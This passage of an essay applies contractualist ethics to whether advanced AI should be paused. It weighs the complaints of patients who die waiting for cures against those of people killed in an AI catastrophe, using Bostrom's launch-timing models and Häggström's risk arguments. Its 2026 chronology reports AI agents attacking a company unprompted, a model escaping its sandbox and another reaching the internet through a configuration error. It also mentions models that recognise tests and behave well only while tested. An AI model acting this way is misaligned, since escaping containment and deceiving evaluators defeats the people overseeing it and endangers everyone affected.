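# Individual complaints against AI risk and against an AI pause: a contractualist comparison

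## What it means to have a complaint against a policy

The debate over whether to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence is partly about whose deaths to risk. Suppose governments delay AI for some years, and a woman dies of a disease two years before doctors begin to prescribe a drug for it. Without the delay, AI systems would have found the drug in time to save her. Now suppose instead that governments do nothing, and the companies building AI lose control of a system that kills nearly everyone, including a healthy man who would have lived another forty years. Each of them has an objection to the policy that led to their death.

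Contractualism is a moral theory on which a policy must be justifiable to each affected person individually. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave it its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists judge a policy by the strongest objection any one person could make to it. Philosophers call one person's objection to a policy a complaint. A person can have a complaint without voicing it, and the dead can have complaints too.

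The woman is a delay victim. She dies during the extra wait for a cure and would have lived if AI development had continued. The man is a catastrophe victim. He dies in an AI catastrophe that a pause would have prevented. An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. He objects to the policy of proceeding, which means continuing to develop and deploy more advanced AI without a deliberate delay.

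The woman's situation has real precedents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He doesn't blame any policy for his father's death, so it isn't a case of a complaint against a pause, but it does show what a few years can cost one person. In the same essay he warns that AI agents more capable than today's, and as badly behaved as some of today's, could do catastrophic damage. (The damage he describes in detail is to the internet and runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is well short of killing everyone.)

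### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's account, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Almost every policy leaves somebody worse off than some other policy would have, so if any objection were enough, almost no policy would pass. A rejection is reasonable when the person's complaint is stronger than the complaints other people would have under the alternative. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, turns this into a rule for comparing the strongest complaint any individual has against each option and choosing the option for which that complaint is weakest.

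Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* sets out two restrictions that determine what may enter the comparison. Under the personal-reasons restriction, a person may reject a principle only because of what it does to her, not because it lowers the total wellbeing in the world or spreads wellbeing unevenly. Under the individualist restriction, nobody may add up the complaints of different people. Each complaint is instead compared pairwise with each competing complaint, and two complaints compete when no available option would satisfy both.

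Scanlon used a case called the Transmitter Room to motivate the individualist restriction. Heavy equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, a technician at a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to run. If they wait until the match ends, his injury won't get any worse, but the shocks will continue for another hour. Should they wait?

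If we decide by adding up benefits, the number of viewers matters, because the lost enjoyment of a large enough audience will outweigh Jones's hour of agony. Scanlon thinks the size of the audience is irrelevant. No single viewer's loss of fifteen minutes of football outweighs an hour of electric shocks, and no viewer's objection gets stronger because millions of other people are annoyed too. Rüger makes the same point with a choice between saving Ann, who has a terminal illness, and relieving any number of other people's mild headaches. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, must let Ann die if there are enough headaches, while a contractualist saves her however many there are.

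Without the personal-reasons restriction, the individualist restriction would be easy to get around. One viewer could object that the rescue destroys millions of hours of enjoyment around the world. Pairwise comparison alone would allow this objection because it comes from one person, even though it counts everyone's losses. With both restrictions in force, the viewer can complain only about the fifteen minutes he himself misses.

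These two restrictions rule out much of the familiar argument about AI. Advocates of a pause point out that a catastrophe would kill some eight billion people and end human history. Advocates of speed multiply the number of people who die of disease each day by the number of days a pause would last. A strict contractualist can use neither argument. Eight billion complaints of death, compared pairwise, are no stronger than one. Some contractualists relax this and allow adding among complaints that are serious enough. The end of human history is not, in itself, anyone's personal loss. But Scanlon allows an impersonal value to strengthen a personal claim, as James (2012) notes about environmental damage in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, and a person's stake in humanity carrying on might work in a similar way. Still, the comparison has to rest mostly on what happens to the woman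 and to the man.

For simplicity, Curran makes the strength of each person's complaint depend on how the policy affects that person's wellbeing. Scanlon himself, as James points out, rejects the idea that wellbeing is all that matters and admits other kinds of complaint. That leaves open whether it also matters how a loss comes about, for example whether someone put the man in danger or merely failed to help the woman sooner. But the size of the loss is the natural place to start.

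A complaint against a policy has to rest on a loss compared with the alternative. Rüger considers a child who dies of a virus when the only alternative was surviving with one paralysed leg. The child has lost a life with a paralysed leg, which is a great deal, but less than a life in full health. The same correction applies to both people here. The woman has lost the years she would have had if AI had proceeded, which would have carried some risk of catastrophe. The man has lost the years he would have had under a pause, when cures would have come later and he might have died waiting for one.

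### Complaints before and after the outcome is known

Jones's case is easy in one respect, since his colleagues can see who is suffering and why. With AI, nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, or which patients will die in the last months before a cure. Rüger, quoting the legal scholar Barbara Fried, observes that most harm is uncertain in this way beforehand. Even a man who aims a gun and pulls the trigger can't be certain of causing harm, because he may have forgotten to load it. So contractualists need an account of what a complaint against a *risk* is, and there are two that they use.

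A person's ex ante complaint against a policy is based on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Curran defines it as the difference between her expected wellbeing with the policy and without it. Expected wellbeing is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing forty years counts the same as losing four years for certain.

An ex post complaint is based on the harm to whoever turns out to suffer it, even if nobody knows in advance who that will be. If someone is certain to die and only the victim's identity is unknown, the complaint has the full strength of a complaint against death. If the harm may not happen, Curran discounts the complaint according to how much the policy changes the probability of the harm.

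The two measures can point in opposite directions, and Curran has a case that shows it, called Side Effects. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. If they go untreated exactly one of them will die, and it is impossible to find out which. A pill would remove the risk for all of them, but it causes nausea. Curran stipulates that the nausea is worse for a person than running the small risk of the disease, and that actually having the disease is far worse than the nausea. (Her text prints the individual risk as 0.001%, which is one in a hundred thousand. One in a million is 0.0001%. Her argument survives the slip, because it rests on the stipulation and not on the figure.)

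If dying reduces a person's wellbeing by 1,000,000 units and nausea reduces it by 5 (both numbers are invented), then a one-in-a-million risk of dying is an expected loss of 1 unit. Anyone who takes the pill swaps that expected loss of 1 for a certain loss of 5, and so is 4 units worse off in expectation.

| | Complaints if nobody gets the pill | Complaints if everyone gets the pill |
|---|---|---|
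| Ex ante | None | 1,000,000 people, 4 units each |
| Ex post | One person, 999,995 units | 999,999 people, 5 units each |

On the ex ante measure, each of the million people has a complaint against the pill and nobody has a complaint against withholding it, so doctors should not give it out. On the ex post measure, doctors should give it out, because the strongest complaint against the pill is a bout of nausea and the strongest complaint against withholding it is a death. (The ex post figure for the person who dies is 5 units short of a million because the pill would have given her nausea.) The facts are the same in both rows. Curran thinks each measure captures something real, because the pill is in nobody's interest when each person considers her own chances, but it matters enormously to the one who would die without it. She credits Stephen John with naming such cases the "absolute prevention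 paradox".

The ex post verdict is so clear because one death is certain. Suppose instead that each of the million runs an independent one-in-a-million risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Any of the million could turn out to have a complaint of death, and Curran discounts these complaints at different rates to reflect the spread of possible death tolls. An AI catastrophe differs even more from the original case because the risk is correlated, meaning that it strikes either everybody exposed to it or nobody.

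Contractualists disagree about which measure to use. James recommends the ex ante measure, and Rüger recommends an amended version of the ex post measure. According to Rüger, Scanlon started with the ex post measure and later changed his position. Two contractualists could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

### What counts as a pause

A pause is a deliberate, enforced delay in developing or deploying the most advanced AI. Pauses can vary widely in length, and the length greatly affects how many people end up in the woman's position. Suppose a cure would reach patients in 2034 if AI development proceeded, and scientists could not find it without the more advanced AI.

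A slowdown of a year or two might push that cure back to 2036. The delay victims would be the patients who die of the disease during the delay and whom the earlier cure would have saved. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He calls this pacing and would not call it a pause, since it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built, either within one country or internationally.

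A fixed moratorium would forbid work above some capability level until a set date. If it lasted ten years, the cure would come in 2044, and the victims of the delay would include many people who are healthy today.

An open-ended ban would last until some condition held, such as good evidence that developers can keep very powerful systems under control. If that condition never held, which is possible, everyone who would ever have needed the cure would have a complaint, possibly including the healthy man. OpenAI has accepted something like the reasoning behind such a ban. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

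A longer pause doesn't automatically do more for people like the man. If developers stop for two years, learn nothing and carry on as before, the catastrophe may come two years later, and he gains only those two years. When people suggested a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thinks today's models do show it. Whether a pause prevents the man's death or only postpones it depends a good deal on whether Amodei is right. The woman would have less to complain about if the pause let medical research with AI continue.

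### The choice in 2026

The choice became practical in 2026. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quoted the line and remarked that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In August OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). By 12 September, when Amodei published his essay, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier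 of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief traced the letter to a petition among staff at the leading AI companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest of those companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Later in September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

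The steps taken that autumn were modest. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and Amodei may extend the delay if he is disappointed with progress on security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

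On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains their proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei wants a law requiring a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, while Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on standards among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that neither proposal would stop development. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A six-week delay at one company probably deprives few patients of a cure, if any. The complaint of a delay victim becomes serious under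 policies that impose longer delays, which neither company is asking for.

Neither policy has the agreement of everyone it affects. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists some obstacles to even a coordinated slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump. The agreement it describes is among the heads of a few companies. Nobody has asked the woman whether she accepts a delay or the man whether he accepts the risk. Proceeding is no better than pausing in this respect, because it happens by default and exposes people to a danger they never agreed to.

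Altman has said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. A vote might settle that politically, but it would not show whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, because that depends on what each person could object to. What actual consent would add is a separate question. Whoever defends a pause owes the woman a justification, and whoever defends proceeding owes one to the man. Since neither can appeal to universal agreement, each has to show that the strongest complaint against their own policy is weaker than the strongest complaint against the alternative.

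## The case that a pause leaves the stronger complaint

People have made the delay victim's complaint in public since at least 2023, when a Twitter user objected to calls for a moratorium on AI development on behalf of the terminally ill, who might not live until Christmas, let alone until the end of a moratorium. The American journalist Kelsey Piper thought he deserved a full answer. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers, and AI able to do their work could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more. A cure for cancer otherwise expected in 2200 might then arrive within years.

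Piper had a personal stake in this. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best shot at living more than a few more years. She wanted to slow down anyway, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the other side that year and claimed that slowing AI costs lives. (Whether blocking a cure also counts as *harming* the patients is a separate dispute.)

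The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues for speed by disputing the usual argument for delay, which is that extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. He says that if AI replaced humanity, civilization would continue with AI minds, which might matter as much as ours. He therefore thinks the usual argument rests on attachment to the human species. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened, but if their interests are what count, their interest in medicine that could save them counts too. Barnett concludes that anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% is personally better off with faster AI, while a risk above 50% would be a good reason to want a delay.

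He also estimates that setting medicine back ten years could cause around a billion premature deaths. That looks too high, because at Piper's rate of 150,000 a day, deaths from every cause come to about 550 million over ten years, and the delay would cause that many only if AI would have prevented all of them. A strict contractualist can ignore the total in any case.

This leaves open how much risk the hope of a cure is worth. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, tries to work that out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely. The 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective.

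### Surgery and Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people already die each day, and the rest of us will die within a few decades.

Bostrom therefore objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because a roulette player could put the gun down and be fine. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect several more months, with a small and growing chance of dying each day. He might die during the operation, but if it works he will get many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how much he values those years, and when to operate depends partly on whether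 a better surgeon will soon be available.

The analogy gets the size of the catastrophe victim's loss right. The man in our example loses forty more years of life, which would still have involved danger and ended in an ordinary death.

The comparison with heart surgery fits the sick better than the healthy. A heart surgeon operates on one patient, who is ill and has agreed to the operation. Building a superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, whether or not they had agreed, including thirty-year-olds who will die eventually but are not ill.

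### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. (World life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Write x for the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

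(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other lifespans and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant yearly risk of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m years, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching comes out ahead if

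x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

In the first example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the two qualities are equal, which again gives 97%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates the limit for a much smaller medical advance, which adds only 20 years of life because ageing remains unsolved.

| Value of a year after launch, compared with now | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years |
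|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

So the argument doesn't depend on people living 1,400 years. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected years would accept a one-in-three chance of death for 20 extra years, and would accept a higher risk if those years were better.

Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill healthy 20-year-olds today. He also notes that x is the chance of extinction, and a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, might not kill everybody. The tolerable chance of building one could therefore be higher still. The model is less conservative in assuming that everyone gets the new medicine on the day of the launch.

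The 97% figure is the break-even point for a choice between developing superintelligence now and never developing it, made by people who value every year of life equally and care about nothing else. Changing any of those conditions can change the answer a lot. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

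### How long to wait

Governments could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage every year, and people go on dying at the old rate until the launch. Each year of waiting therefore costs the average person a chance of about 2.5% (one in 40) of dying before the new medicine arrives. Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk of catastrophe is falling fast enough to make up for that. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

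risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. At that rate, the stopping point is a risk of about 19%. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during the year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. The risk would take eight months to reach the stopping point if it started at 20%, and 9.4 years if it started at 50%.

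Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. When it is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls. The longest waits come between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and safety work reduces it steadily but slowly.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that people value every future year equally, since some people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to about 44%.

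Extra years may also be worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Bostrom represents this with a standard curve from health economics, on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. But he also supposes that life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life now, which increases the loss from waiting. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, using results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for four combinations of starting risk and safety progress.

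| Assumption added | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 20% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 2.6 years |
| 3% yearly discount | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 2.6 years |
| Later life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |
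| Extra years worth less and less | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 2.3 years |

The first column goes from launching now to waiting 29 years and back to launching now, even though beliefs about AI stay the same. People who agree entirely about the danger could still disagree about a pause because they value their own futures differently.

Waiting until the best date doesn't make the launch safe, either. On the assumptions in the last row, the launch still has a 48%, 18%, 21% and 4% chance of killing everybody, respectively. Bostrom's patients have surgery when waiting longer would do them more harm than good, and in some of these cases the operation is still extremely dangerous.

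### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

We have assumed so far that safety improves at a constant rate, but Bostrom doubts that it would. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he does not define precisely) exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work, which he expects to produce a "safety windfall". They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

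In his illustrative example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months after AGI becomes available, by 25% over the following year, by 5% or 10% a year over the next five years, and by 2% a year after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause once AGI arrives is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk, and 3 years if it would carry an 80% risk.

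This is the idea behind his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should gain the ability to build AGI (the harbor) quickly, then be ready to hold back for a while before deploying it widely (berthing). In the same example with a 20% starting risk, if developers could bring AGI forward as far as they liked, they would do best to get it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than by default. Bostrom thinks the arrival of AGI is harder to influence than the length of a pause afterwards, so he treats bringing it forward more as a possibility than as a plan.

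A victim of delay would have much less to object to under this policy than under a ten-year moratorium that began today. The policy still includes a pause. Bostrom objects to early and open-ended pauses, not to all pauses, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Amodei's reason for pacing AI now is partly similar, since he thinks today's models are finally capable enough to be worth studying. He and Bostrom seem to disagree about how capable AI systems must be before it makes sense to slow down.

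No fixed launch date is ideal if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom also models this case, with developers who don't know the true risk and who run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A riskier system is more likely to fail a test. In the example with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI is already available, testing shortens the average pause by two years but slightly raises the risk. Tests help because developers can launch sooner when the results are good and later when they are bad, provided that they act on the results.

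Medicine that arrived without superintelligence would change the picture too. If people became confident that effective anti-ageing treatments were a few years off, most of them could expect to survive a long wait, and waiting would cost them less. Bostrom imagines the rate of age-related decline dropping by 90% within five years. Launching superintelligence in 50 years would then cost people no more in risk of death than a wait of under ten years costs them now. He considers such breakthroughs more plausible if AGI is decades away. He doubts that AI slightly weaker than AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. (It isn't obvious why the treatments a superintelligence designed would escape these delays, as his main model assumes.)

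### Who gains from an earlier date

People differ widely from the average. An old or sick person may die during even a short wait, while a young and healthy one can wait for researchers to do their work. Somebody whose life is miserable has less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a better world. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, and comfortable, secure people a later one.

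His formula shows how far apart they are. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year and that every year of life counts equally. A person with 60 years left should stop waiting when the risk reaches about 13%, and a person with 40 years left at about 19%. With ten years left the figure is 48%. Someone with only two years left should want a launch today even if it had an 82% chance of killing everyone. (These figures give each person a constant yearly risk of death, which is crude for any real patient.)

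Prioritarian moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best wait, because the worse off tend to be the people who gain from speed. Although poor countries have younger populations, the gap in life expectancy is so wide that the average person there has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country. Their youth therefore doesn't make them better able to wait.

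The result then depends on how we judge who is badly off in length of life. Judging by years left gives the old priority and shortens the wait, while judging by years lived so far gives the young priority and tends to lengthen it. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old's claim doesn't seem any stronger. He finds it more plausible to compare people's total years, past and future. In rich countries this still favours a shorter wait, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and so longer lives overall than most older people.

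The healthy man is helped most by the view Bostrom calls the "full cup". It holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little, as though life were a cup that can only hold so much. An eighty-year-old then has little to gain from a cure for ageing and not much to lose in a catastrophe. A thirty-year-old still has forty years to fill, and a reckless launch could take them away. On this view, the best wait before launch is significantly longer. If the woman in our example were eighty, the full-cup view would make her complaint against a pause weak.

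Bostrom replies that people find this plausible because they picture old age as it is now, with its pain, illness, loneliness and dying friends. If medicine restored youthful health, and friends and family could expect to stay alive too, he sees no reason why another year would stop being valuable because someone had already lived seventy. Even now, the very old seem to want to live. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have to make decisions for them systematically underestimated how much they valued the time.

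That is a good reply to the claim that late years are worth little to the person who lives them, but it doesn't answer someone who grants their value and thinks a person who has already had eighty years has a weaker claim to more. Bostrom separates this older "fair innings" view from the full cup, though his own preferred measure partly reflects it. If we compare whole lives, a woman dying at forty has a strong claim to priority over a man who would otherwise reach eighty, but a woman dying at ninety does not.

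### From an average to a complaint

Bostrom's argument is person-affecting but not contractualist. His main models maximize an average over everyone alive, so large enough gains for the sick can offset losses to the healthy, which the individualist restriction forbids. Prioritarianism weights the gains and losses but still sums them. He deliberately leaves out future generations. He planned a second analysis that included them but set it aside, and he says that a full judgement would have to take other factors into account. His arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, and the difference matters to anyone who measures complaints by the final outcome.

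But his formula works for one person as well as for an average, so it can supply the comparison a contractualist needs. At the moment of decision, the woman can expect two more years without new medicine, and the man forty. Both would have 1,400 years after a successful launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year. The table compares their life expectancies with an immediate launch and with a five-year pause. Bostrom doesn't make this comparison himself, but the figures follow from his formula.

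| Starting risk | Person | Launch now | Launch in five years | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Woman | 1,120 years | 103 years | Loses 1,017 years |
| 20% | Man | 1,120 years | 1,094 years | Loses 26 years |
| 50% | Woman | 700 years | 83 years | Loses 617 years |
| 50% | Man | 700 years | 875 years | Gains 175 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, the pause is bad even for the healthy man, because he is slightly more likely to die while waiting than to be saved by the extra safety work. So before the outcome is known, neither of them has a complaint against launching. If the starting risk is 50%, he has a complaint against launching worth 175 expected years, but her complaint against the pause is worth 617. His complaint is stronger than hers only if the starting risk is above about 72%.

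Her complaint is stronger even without very long lives. If success meant 60 more years for each of them instead of 1,400, then at a starting risk of 50% she would lose about 25 expected years from the pause and he would gain about 12. Her loss is larger than his gain because she has only an 8% chance of surviving a five-year wait, while he has an 88% chance.

Her complaint depends on the treatment reaching her in time. If approving and distributing it took five years after the launch, she would probably die before getting it whether or not there was a pause, and her complaint would be much weaker. The strongest complaint against the pause might then come from somebody less ill, who could live long enough to get the treatment without a pause but not with one.

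## The case that imposing AI risk leaves the stronger complaint

On Bostrom's formula, the healthy man's complaint becomes the stronger one when the risk reaches 72%. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, would stop the AI companies at a far lower risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) begins by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. That would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

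Häggström thinks any sane passenger would say no. (Someone with forty years left would be giving up nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes.) He compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman hoped to do people some good, but he risked releasing an AI able and inclined to take control of the world. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, however, and the possible benefit and harm are both much greater than in the driver's case. And unlike the driver, who asks his passengers, Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

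A contractualist would disagree about the stakes, because each passenger and each of the eight billion people could lose the same thing, their own life. The benefit differs, and the taxi case is persuasive partly because nobody in the car is ill. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and a five-minute delay would raise her chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping is now a good bet for her, and her complaint against stopping is much stronger than her family's complaint against a 1% risk. They might still refuse, but refusing would no longer be the only sane answer.

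### The Faust parameter

Nobody can avoid risk altogether, so Häggström has to say how much is too much. He wouldn't mind a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, which is far safer than crossing a street. A one-in-a-million chance that an AI model kills everyone is harder to dismiss:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't base his case on this calculation, because decision theorists still argue about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If future generations are included, with 10¹⁶ possible future people, the same risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. He has some sympathy for this way of counting, but he thinks it is unnecessary when AI might, within a few years, kill people who are alive now.

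A strict contractualist can't use the figure of 8,000 expected deaths, because it adds up the risks of different people. For a man with forty years left, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of 21 minutes. The 8,000 is also not a forecast of how many people will die, since almost certainly nobody would, with a one-in-a-million chance that everybody would.

Häggström therefore turns to what a person would be willing to accept. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and uses it for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working on AI safety with OpenAI, had defined it more narrowly. He meant the highest chance of catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said his own "might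 be as high as 0.02", or 2%. (This is separate from the probability of about 2% that Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls once giving to the classic scenario of AI destroying humanity. That was a forecast.)

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks humanity would accept far less risk. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the acceptable risk of extinction closer to one in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids. At that rate, the total risk would reach 2% after about two million years.

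These numbers are hard to compare because the risks come with different benefits. Aaronson was thinking of a theory of quantum gravity and proofs of famous conjectures, Bostrom's patients get centuries of healthy life, and an asteroid benefits nobody. A Faust parameter also measures only one person's tolerance for risk. If Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for the answers, he has little to complain about when someone exposes him to it for that purpose, but his neighbour, who may not care about quantum gravity, has a strong complaint.

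Häggström doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he doesn't think their present tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used, and a clever enough model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Testers also have to work with the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. Bostrom found that testing could help developers choose when to launch, but that depends on tests they can trust.

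### Thirty-five releases

Suppose everyone did agree on 2%. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 18% after ten releases and 33% after twenty. After 35 it is

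1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

so humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, developers would have to hold each one to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the releases are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that a training method used by every company produces AI that turns against people, and that otherwise all the models are safe. The total risk from 35 releases is then still 2%, because they all depend on the same unknown fact. The real total probably lies between this figure and the one for independent releases, and the risk per release could rise as models become more capable or fall as safety research improves.

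Still, Häggström is right that judging releases one at a time can hide the size of the complaint. The man's complaint should be against the whole policy of proceeding, which might expose him to dozens of gambles. The same goes for the woman's complaint against the policy of pausing. A six-month delay may do her little harm, but if a government finds good reasons for ten such delays, her cure will come five years later.

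### Häggström's reply to Bostrom

Häggström responded to Bostrom's surgery argument in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He was 58, and he wrote that the race to superintelligence would affect his chances of reaching 65. Bostrom had long been one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, but his new paper infuriated Häggström.

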